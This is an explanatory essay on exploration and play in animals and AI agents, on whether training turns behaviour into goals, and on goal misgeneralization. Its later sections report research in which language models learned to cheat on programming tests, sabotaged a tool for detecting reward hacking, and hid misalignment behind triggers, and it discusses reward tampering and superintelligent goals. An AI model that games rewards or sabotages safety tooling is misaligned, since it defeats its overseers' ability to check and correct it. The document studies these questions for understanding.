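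Language models training on math and coding problems usually get each problem separately and can't carry notes from one attempt to the next. By Gwern's argument, they should have little reason to learn to explore. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that such training made models better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts. The reward seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. An agent that works on one long task and remembers its failures would have more reason to explore, because what it discovers early can help it later.

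### Comparing artificial motives with fruit flies

If animals explore because of an intrinsic reward, it should be possible to find out which reward best fits their behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 intrinsic rewards by training one agent on each and comparing the agents' behaviour with that of fruit flies. Each agent had a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, it chose one of seven actions: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping, or grooming. It trained among obstacles and smells for 50 million decisions, without any outside reward.

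The researchers then held the virtual fly in place on a ball in the dark, with no smells, and recorded how it turned the ball with its legs. They compared this with recordings of nine real flies in the same situation. The real flies differed greatly. One turned right 543 times and left 27 times, while another turned left 140 times and right twice.

Nine of the 20 artificial agents never turned or turned in only one direction. They included the agent with the prediction-error reward, which made 14,997 right turns and no left ones. The agent with a learning-progress reward turned left 97 per cent of the time. The best match came from DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", whose reward depends on being recognisable. At the start of each training episode, the agent gets one of 50 labels at random. A second network tries to guess the label from what the agent senses, and the reward is:

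reward = ln q + ln 50

Here q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct label. The reward is 0 when q is 1/50, which is chance level, and about 3.9 when q is 1.

The labels mean nothing at first. But if the agent happens to turn left slightly more often under label 12, the second network can start to use left turns as a clue to the label, and turning left under label 12 then earns reward. An accidental difference can thus become a lasting habit. As with self-chosen targets, the designer sets the rule, but much of what the agent learns to do under it depends on chance.

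DIAYN was given a different label in each of nine test runs, and its preference for left or right varied between runs about as much as it did between the nine flies. Its internal activity also predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for activity in one region of the flies' brains and 50 per cent for guessing. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may have a fairly fixed way of exploring, and that variety between flies lets the population cover more ground. This is similar to Gwern's fleet of robots that each follow a single theory.

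The comparison gave DIAYN an advantage, however. Most of the other rewards produced a single agent without labels, and the researchers compared nine runs of that one agent with nine different flies. Another method also kept one label per run but varied much less, so labels alone don't explain the result. A fairer test would be to train nine separate agents with each reward. Kutscher and colleagues trained only one with each, so an agent that always turned right may have done so more because of that training run than because of its reward.

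The predictions of future turns are also less impressive than they look. The agent's posture and leg movements alone predicted DIAYN's turns with 79 per cent accuracy, almost as well as its internal activity did. The researchers also pooled turns from all nine flies, so a program could make many correct predictions just by recognising the fly that always turned left. Testing the program on flies left out of its training data would rule this out. The study shows that a reward for being recognisable can produce fly-like variety, but it provides only weak evidence that flies have such a motive.

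### What should happen without outside reward

The networks in the fly experiment had stopped learning before the test, so they were no longer using any reward, even their own. They kept turning because training had left them with that tendency. To tell different motives apart, researchers have to let an agent go on learning after they take the outside reward away. The models then make different predictions:

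| Source of exploration | If there has never been outside reward | If outside reward stops and learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction error** | The agent explores, but may get stuck on anything unpredictable | It carries on in the same way |
| **Learning progress** | It explores until it has nothing left to learn | It carries on, and starts again if something changes |
| **Evolved reward for an activity** | It keeps doing the activity, however familiar | It carries on in the same way |
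| **Motor babbling** | It keeps moving at random | It carries on until the designer's program stops it |
| **Self-chosen targets** | It keeps setting targets and trying to reach them | It carries on in the same way |
| **Relabelling with targets from outside** | It learns to reach places, but has no reason to prefer any of them | It does little of its own accord unless somebody gives it a target |
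| **Ordinary reward alone** | It has no reason to learn to explore | It may search for the missing reward for a while, then explore less |

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes a similar difference in how motives fade. Hunger returns some time after a meal, but curiosity about a particular thing usually disappears for good once the animal has learned about it. Old macaques that still rub familiar stones therefore look more like agents with a built-in reward for the activity than agents rewarded for learning.

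Baldassarre also describes a robotics competition that tests whether free exploration is useful. A simulated arm first spends time with some objects without any task or reward, then has to arrange them in particular ways. Its success shows how much it learned. The same design could test Gwern's claim about copying. One group of robots would explore the objects freely, while another would skip that phase and start with the network of a robot that had already explored. If both groups did equally well with familiar objects, the copies wouldn't have needed to explore for themselves. New objects would be a harder test, because the original robot would never have handled them either.

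## What language-model agents do when given no task

Baldassarre's robot arm has some time with the objects before it is given a task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a much longer period without a task. In such an agent, a large language model trained on human writing acts by writing commands. The researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. They put thirteen copies, all called Eko, on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task and no reward.

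### Thirty hours on an island

The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its tallest column, the Spire, was 20 units high. Eko received the position and shape of everything only as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Nobody told Eko that throwing the rock hard enough made new cubes appear.

Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation. The agent kept only its files, including one for past events and one for knowledge and techniques.

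The thirteen agents had the same start but soon did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform. In each of 25 consecutive hours, it drew a new figure on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

In its first hour, Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire, got stuck against the platforms, and laid eight cubes in a ring instead. An hour later it reached the top by standing on two cubes stacked on the rock, then went back down and brought the ring up too. In hour 3 it found that the rock makes cubes, and in hour 4 it used the rock to make the 19 extra cubes it needed to spell "EKO". In hour 5 it threw the ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of the ring.

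Later it mounted the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop and got two cubes through it. It set up ten cubes as bowling pins and knocked down seven with the rock. From hour 15 it mostly made patterns: a sundial (which it noted cast no shadow), stars with different numbers of points, Orion, and a solar system. It took apart the solar system's Sun to get a cube for Pluto. In hour 20 it made up a rule that it had to hop around a pattern from cube to cube without touching the ground, and it applied the rule to later patterns. Most of these details come from summaries that a language model wrote from the transcripts.

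Agent 1 is a clearer case of an accident that became a goal. In hour 4, a cube it had thrown straight up landed on its head and stayed there. The agent called it a hat, wrote a program to walk about with it, and tried to add a second. In hour 10, two thrown cubes collided and landed on its head as a stack, and it then set out to build a stack of three. The researchers have a complete record of the first hat, whereas nobody saw the first corkscrew made by the belugas at the Shedd Aquarium. The act came before the goal, as the behaviour-first account predicts for an individual, although the model was already disposed to treat a cube as a hat.

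### Scoring play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play: the agent makes up its own rules and challenges, returns to activities in new forms, engages in make-believe, and holds its goals lightly. To compare models, they had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read three runs at a time without being told which model had produced each. It picked out episodes and scored each from 0 to 100 on every signature. For example, moving a ball to a target scores 0 for self-made rules, but requiring the ball to bounce exactly three times before it gets there scores 50.

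Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as many points on each signature as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. These are totals, so a model that runs more episodes per hour can score higher even if its individual episodes are no more playful.

A separate catalogue lists 682 episodes that showed at least one signature, but its criteria are generous. Any new goal that the agent sets itself counts under the first signature, so almost anything purposeful that an agent does without a task qualifies. Changing or abandoning a goal counts under the fourth. Agent 9 twice tried to walk around the base of the Spire, got stuck and gave up. The catalogue includes this as play, although giving up on a goal because of an obstacle isn't play.

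Make-believe is also hard to judge, because a heap of cubes may be a monument only because the agent calls it one in its text. The evidence is better when the pretence changes what the agent does. For example, Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, when the real time reached 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand should be.

Agent 10 also provided the best evidence of a goal. It had challenged itself to juggle two cubes, and its program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so it must have been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. It withdrew the record, tried a delay that was too short, lengthened it, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It changed its method to reach an outcome it had chosen, and it rejected a false success that nobody else would have questioned. A coding assistant has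 probably had a lot of training in checking its results, which may explain why the agent was so strict but doesn't explain why it chose to juggle.

### How much came from the instructions

The thirteen agents had no task, but their instructions called each of them "a being living in your world" and told it to take on the persona in a file named SOUL.md. According to this file, Eko is naturally curious, gets bored easily and loves exploring and learning. An agent that explores under these instructions is at least partly following them.

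Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that Opus 4.7 doesn't need the persona to start building and climbing. It is weaker evidence about play, because the researchers compared which activities the agents recorded, not how playful they were, and the catalogue of 682 episodes excludes these five runs. The agents also kept the original templates for their memory files. One template includes an instruction to write down hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, which could prompt experiments by itself.

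Other models given the same persona did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Five agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full instructions. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. In the catalogue, the Claude agents average 38 episodes per run, compared with 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. Each model ran in a different company's coding assistant with its own default instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

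Whenever an agent signalled that it had finished and stopped, as often happened, a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Before the researchers introduced the hourly resets, agents still became less active after a few hours and fell into idling loops.

Because a message kept restarting the agents, the thirty hours don't show whether they would have carried on by themselves, as a young macaque does with its stones. The message didn't force them to act, since some agents repeatedly answered it with a single full stop. Agent 9 did this after building a spiral galaxy, and described it as resting. A better test of spontaneity would let an agent stop for as long as it liked and restart itself at any time, and would count how often it restarted.

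The hourly resets may also have produced some of the variety, because they erased the agent's structures but not its notes about them. Agent 12 went through its list of finished shapes and chose one that wasn't on it. If its butterfly had not been erased, it might have spent longer working on it.

### Imitating people at play

Bowling, Orion and wishing wells come from human culture, and Eko could only have got them from its training. The island's labels may have helped, because Eko received text in which the high places were named "Spire", "Peak" and "Summit", and its training included a great deal of human writing about climbing peaks. Several agents also announced their achievements in a chat channel, although they were alone.

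Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new to the model and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This rules out copying a stored solution, but the model could still be imitating more loosely. It has read thousands of stories about castaways and reports by players of building games, and it could be producing another one in new surroundings. Such a story would have to include real discoveries, because the environment determines which commands work.

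An activity learned by imitation can still become a goal. The infant dolphin that practised bubble rings had seen older dolphins make them, and a child who plays basketball didn't invent the game. The test is whether the agent keeps pursuing the activity when it becomes difficult, as agent 10 did with juggling. Researchers could measure how much the human associations contribute by calling the Spire "object 17" and the ring "object 30", then seeing whether agents still climb the Spire and wear the ring.

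### Other agents left to themselves

An earlier study, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), gave six models from four companies only a memory store and a way to message a human operator. The instructions told them they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became its starting point for the next.

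Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. For example, OpenAI's o3 designed a search method based on ants' scent trails and wrote a program for it that it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

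What the agents did depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 showed each pattern once. Szeider set the randomness of the models' output at or near zero, which should make runs of the same model more alike. That can't be the only reason for the consistency, because Grok 4 was set to exactly zero and still varied. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text and not from self-awareness.

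He also had each model rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience the agent in each run seemed to have. The same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. The play scores are probably more reliable than these ratings, because it is much easier to judge whether an agent followed a rule about bouncing a ball than whether it had inner experience. But Claude Opus 5 judged only Claude models in the comparison of scores, and a judge from another company might have ranked them differently.

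Agents given office files to explore behave less playfully. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes self-directed agents in public-service scenarios, where exploration made up 84.1 per cent of 93,594 turns. About a third of that exploration was rereading files. When the instructions left the task open, only 18.7 per cent of runs led to a document or a self-chosen task. When the task was explicit, 86 per cent of runs produced a document, but agents read the records it was supposed to be about in only half of the runs, compared with 96.9 per cent of the open-ended runs.

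The agents' frequent rereading is a reason to doubt that their exploration shows curiosity. An agent learns nothing new by rereading a file that it remembers and that hasn't changed. It may reread because it has forgotten the contents, or because reading is the safest thing to do when it has no task.

Agents can also keep going just because they were already doing something. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in simulated homes, science laboratories and shops, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still pick an ordinary next action, and some remarked that the task was missing but carried on. They could see what they had done so far, which may have been enough to suggest the next step. Eko starts each hour by reading about what it did before, so it may persist partly for the same reason.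 That can't explain its first hour, when its memory files were still empty.

In these studies, language-model agents tended to do something when they had no task. Szeider and Cloos et al. both found that what the agents do depends strongly on the model. The surroundings seem to matter too, since agents with files read them, agents with only a notebook wrote in it, and agents with cubes built things. But the studies used different models and instructions, so nobody has yet isolated the effect of the surroundings. Testing one model in all three settings with the same instructions would isolate it.

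### What Eko learned

Cloos and colleagues also tested whether the time on the island had made the agents more capable. They gave the thirteen experienced agents, and thirteen new ones with empty memory files, one hour for each of four tasks:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Build as many five-cube towers as possible** | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
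| **Get objects onto the Spire** | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 on average |
| **Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform** | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| **Build the tallest single tower** | Similar heights, but two agents managed only four cubes | Similar heights, all above four cubes |

Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers, so a third requires making more cubes with the rock. A difference as large as 8 against 2 would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). That is modest evidence by itself, but experiments on the memory files support it.

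The model's internal settings never changed, so anything the agents had learned had to be in their files. The researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times each on every task. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six and did as well as before on the other tasks. Agent 7 had wrongly written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. It built taller towers without that note.

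The third deletion concerned a technique that the island's designers hadn't known about. In hour 6, agent 1 threw a cube upward while jumping and it reached a height of 32, when the agent had expected about 26. It guessed that the cube inherited some of its own upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while falling should rise less than one thrown from a standstill, which had reached 19.6. It tried this, and the cube reached 16.3. The island's code contains the rule:

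launch velocity = throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × velocity of the body

GPT-5.5 had added the last term when it wrote the code, without the researchers asking for it. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the effect. When the researchers deleted this discovery from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of one. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, probably because it went back to carrying them up.

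### Useful, but not necessarily because it was useful

Cloos and colleagues conclude that play made the agents more competent. But they compared agents that had spent thirty hours on the island with agents that had spent none, so the improvement may have come from experience in general rather than from play in particular. A fairer comparison group would be instructed to spend thirty hours mapping the island and measuring throws. If that group did just as well, play would have no special advantage over other ways of gaining experience.

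The most helpful techniques came from trying things and measuring the results, which is closer to exploration than to make-believe. Agent 12, which spent most of its time drawing, recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a platform in the tests either.

Even if play did make the agents more competent, this wouldn't explain why they played. They didn't know that tests were coming, and a good score in hour 31 can't have caused agent 9 to lay a circle of cubes in hour 1. The researchers also didn't select the best players to produce later agents. Whatever made Opus 4.7 inclined to play was there before the first session began, so it didn't depend on the tests.

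Exploring could have been useful earlier, during the model's training. If models that looked around unfamiliar files completed more coding tasks, training may have strengthened a general habit of investigating, which would give Eko's experiments a goal-first explanation. The habit of starting a project wherever there are materials could equally be a byproduct of training on one task after another, or of imitating people. The test results fit all three explanations, just as the problems of rats reared without play fit both accounts of how play began.

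Agent 9's history suggests a way to test whether an agent keeps playing after play stops being useful. It had a route up the Spire by hour 2, could make cubes by hour 3 and knew about throwing in mid-jump by hour 13, then kept making patterns until hour 30. Researchers could test one copy of the agent with its notes from hour 13 and another with its notes from hour 30. If the two did equally well, the agent would have kept playing for 17 hours without gaining anything the tests measure. To find out where the inclination to play came from, researchers would have to put versions of the model from before and after each stage of training on the island.

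## Whether training turns behaviour into goals in AI systems

Tests on different versions of a model can reveal an inclination, such as Eko's inclination to play, only after training has produced it. Researchers would like to predict more dangerous inclinations before training starts. They could look at the objective, the quantity that training is designed to increase, and expect the system to pursue it. Or they could ask which behaviour training will strengthen, and expect any goals to develop from that behaviour. AI researchers reached this second, behaviour-first account through the mathematics of reinforcement learning rather than through ethology.

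Suppose a company rewards an agent in training whenever its code passes a set of tests. If the agent comes to aim at passing the tests, it should rewrite them as soon as that is the easiest way to pass. If its goals instead develop from the behaviour that was rewarded, they depend largely on what it did in training. An agent that mostly repaired code might keep repairing code, even where cheating would earn more reward.

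### What a reward does to a network

Many systems learn by a policy-gradient update, which in its simplest form is:

θ ← θ + αR∇ln π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ln π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. R is the reward that followed the action, and α is the learning rate. Designers often subtract an average reward from R, so that disappointing actions become less likely.

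Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. It sets how far the weights move, and the network needn't receive any information about it. Take a cleaning robot that can put rubbish in a bin for a reward of 1, wander about for nothing, or press its own reward button for 100. With invented starting probabilities, a learning rate of 1 and a standard way of turning scores into probabilities (softmax), a single update has these effects:

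| Action | Probability at the start | After binning rubbish once | After pressing the button once instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bin rubbish** | 50% | 73% | Almost 0% |
| **Wander** | 49% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| **Press the button** | 1% | 0.9% | Almost 100% |

After the robot has binned some rubbish, the most rewarding action is slightly less likely than before, because the robot hasn't tried it.

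Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward therefore need not become an agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He doesn't expect the cleaning robot to become one, because training strengthened the decisions that were rewarded, and those were about rubbish. The robot could know what the button does without having any tendency to press it.

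Other things accompany reward too. If the robot always works in a blue room, it is always near a blue wall when it is rewarded, yet nobody expects it to pursue blue walls. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. An agent that already values tidy rooms might avoid the button if it can foresee that pressing it would change its values.

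Turner has since narrowed the argument. He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to an action, but he withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which is closer to the formula. In 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions without planning through a model of the world. He also hadn't analysed the case that now matters most, reinforcement learning that starts from a trained language model.

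### Why a capable system might pursue reward anyway

Pressing the button once by accident is enough to make the robot in the table keep pressing it. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. That could work for a literal button, but it is harder when reward comes from a person's judgement or a set of tests, because every task then offers a chance to influence the score.

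Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Turner that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy. If graders wrongly reject 5 in every 100 sound answers, a system that aims for sound answers would be rewarded for 95 of them, while one that predicts the graders perfectly could be rewarded for all 100 of its answers.

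Lukas Finnveden added that such small gaps may exist between reward and any other goal a system could have. Steven Byrnes answered that training can favour some policies for other reasons, such as a built-in bias towards simpler networks, and that this could outweigh a small difference in reward.

Much of the dispute depends on how much the agent explores. The robot presses the button on only 1 per cent of tries, but a press counts a hundred times as much as binning rubbish, so the policy-gradient update favours the button when averaged over everything the robot might do. Turner's argument works best when the agent never tries the most rewarding behaviour, and Christiano's when the agent tries that behaviour often enough for training to strengthen it.

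A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that Turner's claim fails even for model-free policy gradients, because of meta-learning. For example, the model that Rentschler and Roberts trained to choose between levers had to use its past rewards to pick the next lever, so it needed some way to track reward. But a system can track reward without valuing it, and the task in this case consisted entirely of getting reward.

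The word "reward" adds to the confusion. In theories of natural agency, de Font Reaulx notes, reward is supposed to be both a simple learning signal and something worth pursuing. The policy-gradient formula requires only the learning signal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used small networks. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

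Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but seemed to use it for the wrong goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent would learn.

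Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple program that only moved right, choosing at random whether to jump, got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it sought the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

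An agent that always runs right could have a goal of reaching the end, or just a habit of running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The critic, the part of the network that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A coin made no noticeable difference to these estimates. But the part that chose the actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases.

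If the agent had wanted to be at the wall, it should have stopped or turned back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that its objective was to move right. A habit of going right explains the result just as well, because the agent could meet that objective by doing only what the habit would make it do. It did adjust its jumps to the obstacles, so it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares how probable a system's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. They tried the test on a small grid where the goal had moved. One system went to the goal's old location, and its path was about eight million times more probable if it was pursuing a reward. Another system got stuck, and the fixed rule explained its behaviour better. But the researchers designed these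 cases to be clear, and the calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun.

Two of their other games provide better evidence of a goal. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Each maze had a different layout, so the mouse had to find a new route every time and couldn't rely on a simple habit of moving up and right.

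In the second game, the agent collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened with a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it had already collected.

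Like Köhler's box-stacking chimpanzees, the key-collecting agent seems to have come to pursue a means beyond its usefulness. But its network had stopped learning before the test, so it could not learn that the extra keys were worthless. With further training, the value it had learned to place on keys might have faded.

### What later work found

More varied training largely prevents the mistake in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The mistake was harder to correct in the maze, where the mouse kept using location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

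Designers don't always know which features of training to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that prepares an agent for the levels where it would fall furthest short of the best possible score. The paper also checks why agents fail. In the relevant levels of one version of the key game, an agent could never reach more than three chests, so an agent holding more than three keys was probably overvaluing them. Agents that scored badly on the real goal did well on the mistaken one, which is better evidence of misgeneralization than a low score alone.

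Armstrong and colleagues showed their agent 50 new levels without any reward. Their method then produced two hypotheses about what had been rewarded in training, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end of the level, and a person could choose between them. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both at once. The method is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check it.

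Some failures that researchers call goal misgeneralization may be simple losses of skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that follows a readable decision tree. It had learned to reach one fixed corner past one fixed patch of lava, and it got stuck when either moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill, so getting stuck doesn't show that it has the wrong goal. The readable tree is still an advantage, because the researchers could see the problem before testing the agent.

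### Cheating that spreads

The CoinRun agent got a low reward. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent gets a high reward, as a curious agent does when it keeps watching a noisy TV. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward itself, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to get a low reward, so it would exclude reward tampering.

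In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where such cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, it cooperated with malicious users, and when asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sometimes sabotaged the work.

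The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Betley and colleagues had reported a similar result earlier that year in *Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, but not when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

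*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose clearly once models learned to hack, with no such rise in runs where they never learned. Models that hacked under inoculation prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that didn't hack.

The models with and without permission to cheat trained for the same reward and learned much the same cheating, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. This is a problem for predicting a system's goals from either its objective or the actions that training strengthened, because neither would have been enough to foresee the difference. Researchers also had to know how the instructions described those actions.

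Cushman's account of rationalization suggests an explanation. Someone who cheats without permission might conclude that they are the kind of person who cheats. Permission would give them another explanation for the cheating, just as payment could explain why a child bangs stones. Permission could also affect a network without any such inference. In human writing, people who cheat without permission often do other bad things, so training that strengthens one kind of misconduct may strengthen the others, and permission may weaken that connection.

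*Shallow Beliefs* tested whether changing what a model says about cheating has the same effect as giving it permission to cheat. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model expressed this view far more often, even when the researchers argued against it, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But the documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment. This counts against the idea that permission works by giving the model an opinion about cheating, at least if its answers to questions are a good measure of its opinions.

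Giving a model permission to cheat during training may also work less well than tests suggest. The model could learn to misbehave mainly when it sees something like the sentence that gave permission, and it would then look safe in tests that leave the sentence out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Researchers should therefore also test models in settings that resemble their training.

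### Whether the models have new goals

Language models can sometimes describe their own tendencies without having been told about them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices. The examples never mentioned risk-taking as a trait, but the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure.

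This shows that training on particular choices can change more than those choices, but not that the models had acquired a goal. People can know that they bite their nails without wanting to bite them. A model that valued risk should seek out a gamble when it is offered only safe options, or give something up to get one.

Anthropic's sabotage result looks more like evidence of a goal, because a model that wanted to keep cheating would have a reason to weaken a tool that detects it. But a model with a general tendency towards misconduct might sabotage any task. Three changes to the situation could help tell these explanations apart:

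| What researchers change | If the model has a goal of scoring well | If training spread misconduct generally |
|---|---|---|
| **They block every cheat the model has practised** | It looks for a new one, even at some effort | It has no particular reason to look for a new one |
| **They make honest work score higher than cheating** | It works honestly | It may go on cheating |
| **They let it sabotage code that can't affect its score** | It leaves the code alone | It is as likely to sabotage this code as any other |

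The second test is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it separates the score from the behaviour that used to earn it. Testers must tell the model about the change beforehand and must not train it during the test, because training could teach it the new behaviour.

For now, the reward-hacking studies are good evidence that misbehaviour spreads, but weak evidence that a new goal is behind it. The spread could still be dangerous, because a model that sabotages a safety tool causes its company much the same problem whether it was protecting its score or imitating a villain.

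### Intelligence and strange goals

If means can become ends, the goals of a very intelligent system might depend on accidents of its training. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence would do little to rule out strange goals. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle and with few exceptions, how intelligent an agent is places no limit on which final goals it can have. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

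Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending this modest claim about possibility but then arguing as if we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

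Intelligent animals give the modest claim some support, since dolphins blow bubble rings and orcas attack rudders for no known benefit. But such goals aren't arbitrary. Knowing how whales breathe and how macaques handle food, one could have guessed more about their games than from their intelligence alone.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that strange minds are possible. It disputes that a system which keeps improving itself would remain devoted to a crude goal left over from training. Its argument has three main steps:

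1. Under selection, things that begin as means harden into ends.
2. Intelligence improves every other means, so agents that value it for itself have an advantage in almost any environment.
3. An agent devoted to paperclips has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals without this burden should eventually win.

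The essay doesn't claim that the winners would be kind to people.

The first step fits the behaviour-first account, and the agent that collected useless keys is a small example. The second is weaker because selection acts on what agents do, and an agent that studies physics to make more paperclips behaves like one that values physics for itself, at least until it starts making paperclips. Bostrom predicts that agents will behave this way, since knowledge and survival help with almost any goal. The essay concedes that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for itself, so its argument needs the third step.

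Nobody has measured the burden in the third step. Bostrom points out that an agent might simplify its own goals if storing or processing them took too many resources, which could favour a crude goal over a complicated one. A goal that uses few resources might also survive for the same reason that a nearly harmless kind of play can. A system that used a thousandth of its resources to make paperclips would be only slightly worse off than its rivals.

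Intelligence has disadvantages, because thinking takes energy and time. A commenter on the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that large numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's reply is that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

The argument also depends on competition, because a system that had already defeated its rivals would face much less selection. The essay answers that staying in control would still require a great deal of intelligence. That is plausible, but a system could use intelligence to stay in control without valuing it for its own sake.

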